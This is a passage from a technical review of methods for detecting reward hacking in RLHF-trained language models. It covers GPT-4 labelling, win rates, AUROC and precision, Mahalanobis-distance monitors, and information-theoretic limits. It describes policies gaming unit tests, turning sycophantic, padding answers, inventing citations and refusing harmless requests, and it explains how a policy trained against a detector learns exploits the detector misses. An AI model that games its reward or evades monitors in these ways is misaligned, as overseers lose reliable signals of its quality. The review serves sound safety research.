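A gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgment, so if it rewards length, the test counts longer answers as better. In Miao and colleagues' 2024 simulation, the gold model also labelled the proxies' training pairs. The proxies could still learn artifacts that correlated with those labels, but any bias in the gold model counted as true quality.

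Miao and colleagues also didn't use the simulation to test their detector, CSI, which measures how far clusters of policy responses lie from SFT responses in InfoRM's latent space. They used the simulation to show that InfoRM reduces hacking, then checked CSI on separate runs without a gold score. Computing CSI in the simulation would have shown how many steps before or after the gold score's peak the detector gave a warning.

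### GPT-4 with a list of symptoms

For the runs without a gold score, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of common hacking behaviours: excessive caution, answers that miss what the user asked, and repetitive or meaningless text. They did this for CSI in 2024, then for energy loss and MOP in 2025.

Some of these failures are easy to recognize. For example, a policy trained with a standard reward model refused when a user asked about keeping a chinchilla as a pet, citing human dignity and the rule of law, and then repeatedly advised the user to seek support. A detector that flags this response could still miss a fluent answer with an invented citation.

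Suppose GPT-4 labels responses as hacked by checking them against a list of known symptoms. Of 100 hacked responses, 60 show a listed symptom, and the other 40 contain invented citations, which GPT-4 labels as normal. Judged by these labels, a detector that flags only the 60 appears to catch every hacked response, although it catches 60%. A better detector that flags all 100 appears to raise 40 false alarms. Labels based on known symptoms therefore can't show that a detector finds unknown ones, and can make a detector that does look worse.

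In the energy loss experiments, GPT-4's agreement with human judgement was over 95%, which suggests that it applies the list as people would. The 2024 InfoRM paper reports no agreement figure for its hacking labels, and Miao and colleagues cite the energy loss paper when they describe the labels for MOP. The labels for all three detectors therefore rely on this one measurement for support.

That figure is less reassuring if few of the checked responses were hacked. Suppose people label 50 of 1,000 responses as hacked and GPT-4 also labels 50, but only 25 responses are in both groups. They agree on 95% of responses, but half of GPT-4's hacking labels are wrong, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0.47. If each had labeled half the responses as hacked, 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. If the people used the same list as GPT-4, their agreement also wouldn't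 show that the list is complete.

### Win rates judged by a model

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to those of another model. If a policy's win rate against the SFT model rises and then falls, the policy has probably started hacking. Win rates are therefore useful for testing run-level detectors, but they don't identify which responses are hacked. A policy's win rate can still rise if it improves on 90% of prompts and hacks the other 10%.

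Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, using the prompt that had the highest human agreement in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark. For the energy loss experiments, they also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human judges. But they acknowledge in the 2024 paper that GPT-4's win rates depend on how the prompt is structured.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. On harmlessness prompts, the 2024 InfoRM policy won 57.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, tied 26.2% and lost 16.6%. Leaving out ties, as Miao and colleagues did when choosing hyperparameters in 2024, gives a win rate of 77%. Counting each tie as half a win, as they did in both 2025 papers, gives 70%. Curves that use different formulas therefore aren't directly comparable.

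A judge can also share a policy's mistakes. In one example from the 2024 paper, the prompt is about how people discovered that the Earth is round and why they first believed it was flat. The InfoRM policy's answer repeats the myth that the medieval Church thought the Earth was flat, when educated people in medieval Europe generally accepted that it was round. The accompanying commentary calls this answer the most comprehensive and informative of the four. The other policies' answers contain similar errors, so InfoRM may still deserve the win, but a win doesn't mean that an answer is correct.

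The win rates and the hacking labels both come from GPT-4, which makes the two checks less independent. If GPT-4 is biased toward a polished style, it may favor responses in that style and also fail to label them as hacked. Both 2025 papers add a third check, the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space. This is the same signal that MOP measures.

### Tasks with checkable exploits

Hidden unit tests avoid many of these problems. A program that prints the expected outputs for the visible tests will usually fail on new inputs, however convincing its code looks. But failing hidden tests doesn't prove that the policy gamed the visible ones, because a genuine attempt at the task can also fail on an unusual case. Beigi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to identify gaming, so their gaming rate still depends on GPT-4's judgement.

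Evaluators can check for sycophancy when a question has a known answer, but they have no reference answer for judging whether praise for a poem is excessive. ROUGE-L is a weaker check than a known answer, because a summary can overlap heavily with its reference and still get an important fact wrong.

Checkable tasks can also show how quickly a detector must react. On Llama-3.1-8B, Beigi and colleagues compared proxy reward with true performance throughout training. For sycophancy, the two rose together for a long time before separating. For length, true performance peaked early and then declined. The two separated earliest and most sharply for code. A detector that runs every few hundred steps might catch reward hacking in time on sycophancy but miss it on code.

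They also say that true performance on code collapsed to below the SFT model's. This is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the PPO policy had a higher Pass@1 than the SFT model. The two results may come from different measures or different points in training.

### Which detectors have error rates

Plots provide most of the evidence for CSI, energy loss and MOP, while the two methods from Beigi's group have numerical detection scores. MOP's outlier test uses Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of the SFT responses, scaled by how much those responses vary in each direction. A shift of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where their standard deviation is 2, but as 4 where it is 0.5.

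| Detector | Labels used to test it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | GPT-4 with a list of symptoms | Two-dimensional plots of responses, and CSI during training |
| Energy loss | GPT-4 with a list; InfoRM outliers for summaries | Histograms of hacked and normal responses |
| MOP | GPT-4 with a list | Histograms of Mahalanobis distance, and MOP during training |
| IR3's flagged features | Examples of known kinds of hacking | AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 |
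| ARA's auditor | Preferred responses and known exploits | AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84, with false positive and false negative rates |

Histograms can show that two groups differ, but a developer also needs to know how many responses from each group fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Two-dimensional plots are even less reliable. The plots for CSI and MOP use t-SNE, which is designed to keep nearby points together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters. In 2024, Miao and colleagues used such plots to argue that hacked responses were outliers, and built CSI on Euclidean distance. In 2025, they found that hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when they measured Euclidean distance in the full latent space of Llama2-7B's reward model, while Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups much better. This weakens the case based on the plots, but it doesn't prove that CSI fails,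 because CSI measures distances between cluster centres and SFT responses.

The training curves of CSI and MOP also don't show that outliers indicate hacking, and the evidence for that link still depends on GPT-4's labels. In a 2024 run with a standard reward model, CSI on helpfulness prompts rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared in the latent space. This shows that CSI measures outliers, as it was designed to do.

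The evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests. Miao and colleagues tested CSI on 16 datasets, but these appear to have supplied prompts for the same trained policies. If one policy starts refusing harmless requests at step 650, CSI may jump at step 650 on all 16. They tested MOP on 15 datasets and four language models, which is better, but 15 sets of responses from one policy still come from only one training run.

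The runs with InfoRM provide some evidence about false alarms. In the 2024 runs, the InfoRM policy beat the SFT model on 57% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 16%, while CSI stayed much lower than in the standard run. In the 2025 runs, MOP also stayed low with InfoRM while win rates improved. So a policy can improve, as judged by GPT-4, without triggering either detector. But InfoRM supplied both the reward and the latent space in these runs. A run that improved a lot under a different reward model would be a more demanding test.

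Miao and colleagues also found in 2024 that the InfoRM settings with the best win rate had the lowest CSI, and they suggest using CSI to choose settings. If they computed each CSI in the latent space of that run's own reward model, the comparison would be unreliable, because the bottleneck strength and the number of dimensions can affect distances in the latent space even if the policy's responses stay the same.

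None of these curves gives a warning time relative to a gold score. Miao and colleagues call CSI's detection timely, but they also list latency as a limitation, because each check requires generating and scoring responses to a test set. One could measure the delay by subtracting the step at which the gold score peaks from the step at which the detector first raises an alarm. Repeating this over many runs, including healthy ones, would show how early the alarms are on average and how often they are false.

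Beigi and colleagues ran one test designed to make their auditor fail. Because ARA selects its hacked training examples partly by how far they depart from the preference direction, the auditor might have learned only to measure that departure. They therefore collected genuine responses that departed from the direction and exploits that followed it. The average AUROC of a simple probe of the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than guessing, while the auditor's fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. An equivalent test for MOP would use excellent responses far from the SFT cluster and exploits inside it.

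### Precision and the share of hacked responses

Precision, the share of flagged responses that are really hacked, depends heavily on how common hacking is, while AUROC doesn't. In the earlier example, 2% of responses were hacked and the detector caught 90% of those, but with a false alarm rate of 5%, nearly three in four flags were wrong. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which MOP's usual threshold should give on SFT responses, the detector flags 18 hacked responses and about 10 others in every 1,000, so its precision is about 65%.

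Now suppose the policy improves and its good responses look less like SFT responses, which raises the false alarm rate to 10%. The detector still flags 18 hacked responses, but it also flags 98 good ones, so precision falls to about 16%. The table shows how the result changes when hacking is more common.

| False alarm rate | 2% of responses hacked | 26% hacked | 50% hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 97% | 99% |
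| 10% | 16% | 76% | 90% |

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA's auditor on a balanced set in which 50% of the responses are exploits. During training, the share of the policy's outputs in the high-reward region that the auditor treats as exploitative reached 26% for sycophancy and 42% for code. These shares depend on the auditor's own boundary, so they aren't independent measurements of hacking. With the reported error rates for sycophancy, 6.8% false positives and 8.6% false negatives, the auditor's precision would be 93% on the balanced set but only about 22% if 2% of responses were hacked. Such low precision would be a serious problem early in a run, when a warning would be most useful.

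The test set also has to be large enough. Five false alarms among 500 good responses suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If 2% of responses are hacked, those limits correspond to precision of 85% and 44%. Good responses with very high rewards can be especially scarce. Among the code responses with proxy rewards above 0.85 in one of Beigi and colleagues' plots, 303 are exploits and only 2 are genuine. A detector that flagged all 305 would have a precision of 99%, and two genuine responses are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

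Higher false alarm rates also affect run-level detectors. In the example, the share of flagged responses rises from 2.8% to 11.6% although the amount of hacking hasn't changed. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a share of 11.6% would mean that about 12% of responses were hacked. Without labels from that stage of training, a developer can't tell whether hacking or the false alarm rate has increased.

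### ODIN and InfoRM in ARA's comparison

ARA's experiments include ODIN and InfoRM as baselines, so a different research group has tested both. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B. Lower is better for sycophancy, length and code gaming, and higher is better for the other measures.

| | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
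| SFT model | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 71.8% | 77.4 | 346 | 23.3 | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 57.6% | 67.8 | 271 | 22.7 | 47.9% | 32.1% |
| ODIN | 52.3% | 64.1 | 198 | 23.6 | 41.6% | 33.7% |
| InfoRM | 48.1% | 62.6 | 211 | 23.1 | 39.2% | 33.4% |

InfoRM and ODIN both reduced all three kinds of hacking compared with PPO, but reducing sycophancy also reduced helpfulness a lot. InfoRM reduced sycophancy by 1.6 points for each point of helpfulness lost, while ODIN and the KL penalty each reduced it by about 1.5. On this task, the effect of InfoRM and ODIN looks much like that of a stronger KL penalty. On code, both reduced gaming more than the KL penalty did and solved more problems.

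As expected from its design, ODIN produced the shortest summaries of the three methods. It also had the highest ROUGE-L, so removing length from the reward didn't make the summaries worse by that measure. Its effect on sycophancy and code is more surprising, because ODIN targets only length. Sycophantic answers may tend to be longer, or the quality score may push the policy less hard in every direction. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

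The sycophancy results also show how much the choice of quality measure matters. InfoRM's helpfulness score was 62.6 against PPO's 77.4, so it gave up a large part of PPO's improvement on that measure. But when GPT-4o compared each policy with the SFT model, InfoRM had a win rate of 61.9% and ODIN 62.8%, both slightly above PPO's 60.7%.

Beigi and colleagues compared their own method, ARA, with ODIN and InfoRM, and ARA did better on all six measures. Their hyperparameter table covers only ARA, so it is hard to judge how carefully they tuned the other two. Tuning can matter a great deal, as in the mathematics experiment where the InfoRM policy collapsed with its recommended KL weight. The energy loss paper has the same limitation. Using Llama3-8B, Miao and colleagues found that their EPPO policy beat ODIN on 61% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 11%.

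These comparisons measure how well the methods mitigate reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues used ODIN and InfoRM only as reward models and didn't test whether CSI, MOP or ODIN's length score could warn of it. InfoRM's lower rate of code gaming is therefore not evidence that outliers in its latent space would have identified the programs that gamed the tests.

### A test that needs no latent access

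Evaluator Stress Tests, a method from Shihab and colleagues, change a response in ways that shouldn't affect its quality and check whether its score changes. They need only the response's text and score, so a developer can use them when they can query a reward model but can't see its activations.

Suppose a policy's answer scores 3.0 and the SFT model's answer scores 1.5. Removing the headings and bold text from the policy's answer, with the content unchanged, lowers its score to 1.8, so formatting accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained. If the score had only dropped to 2.9, formatting would account for just 0.1 points.

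Someone has to check that the edited answer is as good as the original, because if removing a table makes an answer harder to follow, a lower score is justified. The tester must also choose the right edit. A formatting test would miss an invented citation, and removing the citation changes the content as well as the style. But the method can help check latent-space detectors without relying on GPT-4's list. If responses with high Mahalanobis distances also lose most of their reward when the formatting is removed, that supports the claim that MOP is detecting an exploit.

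### Model size and independence

The policies in Miao's and Beigi's experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. In 2024, Miao and colleagues wrote that InfoRM had not yet been explored on much larger models, and their 2025 experiments used newer models of about the same size. In related work, HARVE's edit improved a 20-billion-parameter reward model, and Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, but neither experiment involved training a policy with reinforcement learning.

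Larger models could make reward hacking easier or harder to detect. A larger reward model may separate quality from style more clearly, which would help a detector, but a more capable policy may find exploits that look more like good answers. Subtler exploits may require a larger detector, as code gaming did for ARA, though all three of ARA's tasks used policies of similar size.

The three papers on CSI, energy loss and MOP have five authors in common and use the same method to label hacked responses. If GPT-4's list omits an important kind of hacking, all three evaluations are likely to miss it. Independent researchers could use the published InfoRM code on a task with hidden answers, train several policies to different levels of true performance, and report how often CSI and MOP flag each one.

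## When exploitation and legitimate improvement look the same

Better tests would give developers reliable error rates for these detectors, but some errors come from limits in the information a detector receives, and a better algorithm couldn't remove them.

### Distinctions missing from the latent representation

Suppose a reward model gives the same latent vector to an answer with a real citation and an answer with an invented one. Any detector that uses only this vector must treat the two answers alike, whether it is a distance test, a linear probe or a large classifier.

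A weaker version of this limit applies when the vectors merely overlap. Let p(s) be the probability that an exploitative response has latent vector s, and q(s) the same probability for a legitimate improvement. A detector flags s with probability D(s). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of exploits it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of improvements it flags. Then

TPR − FPR = Σ_s D(s) [p(s) − q(s)] ≤ ½ Σ_s |p(s) − q(s)|.

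The right side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. A detector reaches the bound by flagging exactly the vectors where p(s) > q(s).

In this invented example, every response falls into one of three regions of latent space:

| Region | Exploitative responses | Legitimate improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Padded text | 60% | 5% |
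| Text with formal citations | 40% | 45% |
| Clear reasoning without citations | 0% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0.55. Flagging only padded text catches 60% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of improvements, and this difference of 55 points is the largest possible. Flagging citations too catches every exploit but wrongly flags half the improvements, so the difference falls to 50 points.

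Now suppose the developers remove the reward for padding, and citations come to dominate both groups. If the exploits are 10% padding and 90% citations, and the improvements are 5% padding, 90% citations and 5% clear reasoning, the total variation distance between the two groups is only 0.05, so hardly any of the remaining exploits can be told apart from improvements.

The bound also limits AUROC, which can't exceed 1 − (1 − δ)²/2 when the total variation distance is δ. ARA's auditor had an AUROC of 0.82 on sycophancy, so δ must have been at least 0.4 on its test data. The reward model's activations therefore contained information about those exploits, though they may contain none about others.

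An information bottleneck increases the overlap by adding noise. In the earlier InfoRM example, the second latent dimension had means of −0.2 and 0.3 for the two responses and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a total variation distance of 0.22 between the two distributions. If only this dimension recorded whether a citation was real, no detector using the sampled vector could have a TPR more than 22 percentage points above its FPR. A detector could use the means instead of the noisy samples, but that wouldn't recover anything the encoder had dropped.

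In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models for mathematics use the question at all. They sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the one with the highest reward, and measured average accuracy on four problem sets. They used the Skywork reward model to select from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the Llama reward model to select from 8 solutions by a 1-billion-parameter policy.

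| Input to the reward model | Skywork, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 64.7% | 24.0% |

When the question was removed, the Skywork model kept almost all of its gain and the Llama model kept more than two-thirds. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent. However, substituting the wrong question eliminated nearly all the gain, so the models do respond to a mismatch when a question is present. Solutions also tend to restate the numbers in a problem, so removing the question may remove little information.

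These experiments measure only the score. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same score, but their latent vectors could still be very different. Similarly, InfoRM's score responded weakly to wrong final answers in the CausalRM experiments, but its latent vectors could have responded more strongly.

A direct test would be to train a new classifier to separate exploitation from legitimate improvement using the latent vectors, then measure it on fresh examples. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate estimates a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two classes' latent distributions. If the classifier failed, that would be weaker evidence that the classes can't be separated, because a better classifier might succeed.

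The bound applies only to detectors that use the latent vector. A program that looks up each citation could distinguish real ones from invented ones even if their vectors were identical.

### What preference labels leave undetermined

A richer latent representation wouldn't solve the problem if the labels don't show which of its features people value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which reward functions would produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt is harmless because it doesn't change which answer is best.

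Their theorems show that preference data can determine the reward, apart from harmless adjustments and the values of situations that can't occur, but only under strong assumptions. The theorems assume that annotators compare every possible pair of behaviours many times and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

Random mistakes by annotators help reveal how far apart the rewards are. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, annotators choose the second over the first 73% of the time and the third over the second 88% of the time. If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order, and rewards of 0, 2 and 3 would fit equally well. The spacing matters when a policy must choose between always giving the middle answer and giving one of the other two at random. The random choice averages 1.5, so it is better if the middle answer's reward is 1 and worse if it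 is 2.

Real annotators compare only a tiny share of possible responses. If a response is unlike any they compared, their labels hardly constrain its reward, which then depends mostly on the reward model's architecture and training. Skalse and colleagues describe the same problem for a reward function learned in one environment and used in another with very different reachable states.

Even complete coverage wouldn't remove a consistent bias. If annotators always give extra credit for length, the reward that best explains their choices also gives that credit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume people choose the way the learning algorithm expects.

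In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect of varying the correlation between two desirable features, truthfulness and instruction-following, in the training data. They took ratings of both features from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest.

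| Correlation in training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on familiar data, but by 6.7 points on data where the correlation was negative. An ordinary held-out test would therefore barely reveal the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so this is a realistic concern.

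More data can help unless the correlation is perfect. In a simple linear model, estimating each feature's effect as precisely as with no correlation takes about 5 times as many examples when the correlation is 0.9, and about 50 times as many when it is 0.99.

### Why unlabelled responses can't settle it

A method might instead try to separate quality from length using only the responses. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. If two or more independent factors generate the data, infinitely many other sets of factors could have generated exactly the same data, and every factor in those sets depends on all the original ones.

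Suppose quality q and length ℓ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Define

u = (q + ℓ)/√2 and v = (q − ℓ)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal, and together contain the same information as q and ℓ. A model that treats u and v as the basic factors fits the responses as well as one that uses q and ℓ. But a monitor that tracked u would give the same value, 1.41, to a response with q = 2 and ℓ = 0 and to one with q = 0 and ℓ = 2.

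The same method works for other continuous distributions. One converts each factor to a standard normal by matching percentiles, mixes the factors as above, and converts them back.

Reward models have preference labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But those labels identify only the mixture of features that annotators reward. CausalRM tries to separate quality from artifacts without labels for either, so it still faces the problem the theorem describes.

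Real data may also have structure that a method with the right assumptions could use. To look for it, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers couldn't identify the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. The study used small images rather than text, but a developer comparing several disentangled reward models could have similar trouble telling which one had worked.

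### Data that would break the tie

The most useful extra data would be pairs of answers that differ in only one factor, such as the answer and padded copy proposed earlier. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that, under weak assumptions, pairs of observations that share some factors can make the factors identifiable, even if nobody records which ones changed. Two independently sampled answers are poorly suited to this because they usually differ in accuracy, length and tone at once.

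*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when labels for some factors, pairs that match on a factor, or pairs ranked by a factor guarantee that a model separates the factors correctly. A preference label also ranks a pair, but by an unknown mixture of factors. Asking annotators separately which answer is more accurate and which is easier to read would provide a ranking for each of these factors.

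Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend varying one feature at a time. Another of their experiments used Anthropic's preference collection, which contains helpfulness judgements on one set of prompts and harmlessness judgements on another. They used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness judgements on harmful requests. The results suggest that a better architecture can't replace data on those combinations.

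All three of their reward models scored just below 55% on the missing combinations when trained only on the original ones. One used an adversary to remove information about the type of prompt, much as CausalRM uses one to remove information about preference. As they added missing combinations to the training data, accuracy rose for all three models, and the adversary then helped considerably. Miao and colleagues used the same Anthropic collection for InfoRM, so its labels also provide little evidence of how far people who want helpful answers would value caution on a harmful request.

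Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than either alone if each rules out reward functions the other allows. Unit tests and human preferences might be such a pair for code, since tests check whether a program works and people can judge whether it is readable. More preference labels of the same kind wouldn't have this effect.

### New skills as false alarms

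Using distance from the SFT model's responses to detect reward hacking causes false alarms when the policy learns something new. Suppose the SFT model can't solve olympiad problems and reinforcement learning teaches the policy to solve them. The SFT responses contain no correct solutions, so the new ones may lie far from them. If 30% of the policy's responses use the new skill and a Mahalanobis test flags all of them, MOP is about 31%. MOP would be the same if the flagged 30% were one repeated refusal.

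A large enough improvement must produce a large distance. With a linear reward head, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Mahalanobis distance ≥ |reward − mean SFT reward| / standard deviation of SFT rewards.

A response whose reward is 14 standard deviations above the SFT average must therefore have a distance of at least 14, regardless of how it got that reward. The same minimum applies to a response 14 standard deviations below the average, because the test does not distinguish rewards above the average from rewards below it.

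The test may not flag smaller improvements. The table shows the chance that it flags an SFT-like response after a shift in one direction, assuming Gaussian latent vectors and a threshold that flags 1% of SFT responses.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Flagged with 128 dimensions | Flagged with 1 dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 28% |
| 3 | 4% | 66% |
| 6 | 40% | over 99% |
| 10 | 99% | over 99% |

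With 128 dimensions, a moderate shift in one dimension is hidden by ordinary variation in the other 127. These figures are only a rough guide to MOP, because InfoRM's reward head is a small nonlinear network and Miao and colleagues transform the latent vectors further before testing them.

The calculation fits their finding that responses without hacking symptoms stay close to the SFT cluster. But the evaluation used mainly chat prompts, and the SFT models had already learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, so the policies were probably refining existing abilities more than gaining new ones. The result may also depend on InfoRM, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space did not reliably indicate hacking.

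The test proposed earlier, on checkable tasks, would measure this kind of false alarm best if the SFT model could solve almost none of the problems.

### Exploits that stay close to SFT responses

The tolerance that keeps the test from flagging moderate improvements also makes it miss moderate exploits. In the 128-dimensional example, the test catches only 4% of exploits that shift one dimension by three standard deviations.

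Sycophancy is even harder to catch this way because the SFT model is already sycophantic. In the ARA experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% for the SFT model and 67.6% for the PPO policy. A test that flags 1% of all SFT responses can flag at most 2.9% of the sycophantic ones, even if every response it flags is sycophantic. If the policy's sycophantic answers look just like the SFT model's, the near-doubling of sycophancy would raise the share of flagged responses from 1% to no more than 2%.

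Comparing the two sets of responses as a whole could reveal this change, because the share in the sycophantic region has risen by more than 33 percentage points. The developer would still have to find out whether the change was good.

Research on out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognize inputs unlike a network's training data, has found a similar weakness. According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Mahalanobis distance is highly effective at detecting inputs that differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style, but often fails on inputs that are similar to it. The paper's tests include telling apart CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

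Its proposed fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance from a broader background distribution, so variation common to both distributions largely cancels out. This improved AUROC by up to 15% on a genomics benchmark. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cautions that the relative version relies on statistical assumptions that often fail on varied data, and works less well in high dimensions. Using it to detect reward hacking would also require choosing a suitable background distribution.

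Detection also depends on which layer is tested. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) used chest X-rays and found that different kinds of unusual input were easiest to detect at different depths of the network. MOP tests only InfoRM's latent vector, near the end of the reward model, so it could miss an exploit that is easier to detect in an earlier layer.

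None of these three papers studied reward hacking. But a sycophantic answer can have the same topic, length and style as an honest one, so the two may be at least as hard to tell apart as two similar sets of photographs. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a coherent solution to a slightly misread problem would also be hard to tell from a correct one. It has the consistency that reward models score highly, so its latent vector may well lie among those of correct solutions.

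### Detectors used as training penalties

Goodhart's law applies to detectors as well as rewards. Once developers subtract a detector's reading from the reward, the policy can increase its reward by hacking less or by hacking in ways the detector misses.

Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are exploits that the detector flags, 5% are exploits it misses, and 75% are good. A training penalty makes the flagged exploits 20 times less likely relative to the other responses.

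| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged exploits | 20% | 1.2% |
| Missed exploits | 5% | 6.2% |
| Good responses | 75% | 92.6% |
| Share of exploits that the detector catches | 80% | 17% |

The penalty has reduced hacking from 25% to 7.4%. But the detector's reading is now 1.2%, which understates the remaining hacking by a factor of six. If the missed exploits earn more reward than good responses, further training will make them more common without raising the reading.

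The IBL penalty puts a detector in the training objective by lowering each response's reward in proportion to its Mahalanobis distance. Miao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which lowers the reward where little data supports it. New skills may therefore lose reward along with exploits.

MOP stayed low with IBL, but this is weak evidence about hacking because the IBL penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP measures. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence, since they weren't part of the objective. Across four language models, the policy with IBL won 35% to 44% of harmlessness comparisons against the policy trained with InfoRM alone, and lost 16% to 20%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 26% to 32% and lost 19% to 28%. The penalty therefore seems to have improved these policies, especially on the harmlessness prompts, where hacking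 was most common. The win rates don't show whether MOP can still detect the hacking that remains.

### Refreshed, retrained, held-out and combined detectors

Developers could reduce false alarms on new skills by refreshing the reference distribution, replacing the SFT responses with responses from a later checkpoint so that the new skill counts as normal. But gradual hacking could then count as normal too. If an exploit shifts the policy's responses by one standard deviation between refreshes, the 128-dimensional test flags only slightly more than 1% of responses each time. After ten refreshes, the responses have moved ten standard deviations from the SFT model, and the original reference would have flagged about 99% of them.

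Checking the new reference responses by hand or with a program would reduce this risk. Miao and colleagues compare every policy with the SFT model, so the published evidence for MOP doesn't cover refreshing the reference responses.

Retraining the detector on new exploits could help it catch the ones it misses. ARA's results offer some support, but they don't show whether repeated retraining would keep up with new exploits, because Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor before training the final policy. The poor transfer between code gaming and the other exploits also suggests that each new kind of exploit may need its own examples. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

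A held-out detector is used only as a check, not in training, and it should use different information from the detector in the objective. MOP is a poor check on IBL because both use the same distance. The EPPO experiments are closer to this design because EPPO penalizes energy loss in the policy, while Miao and colleagues also looked for outliers in InfoRM's latent space.

Using a held-out detector to choose between checkpoints puts some optimization pressure on the detector, but much less than training against it does. Picking the best of 16 checkpoints is a single choice, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over thousands of responses.

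Combining detectors can greatly reduce false alarms if they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where 2% of responses were hacked, a single detector had a precision of 27%. If the developer adds an equally accurate detector with independent errors and acts only when both flag a response, the two catch 81% of hacked responses and wrongly flag 0.25% of the others, for a precision of 87%. But combining them gains nothing if both flag the same responses, as two distance measures could easily do when a policy learns a new skill.

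The chest X-ray study suggests combining detectors from different layers, though its evidence comes from medical images. For reward hacking, the most promising option may be to combine a latent-space detector with a check that doesn't use the latent space, such as a citation lookup or a hidden unit test. This check could tell a good response from an exploit when the reward model gives both the same vector, but only for properties that a program can verify.
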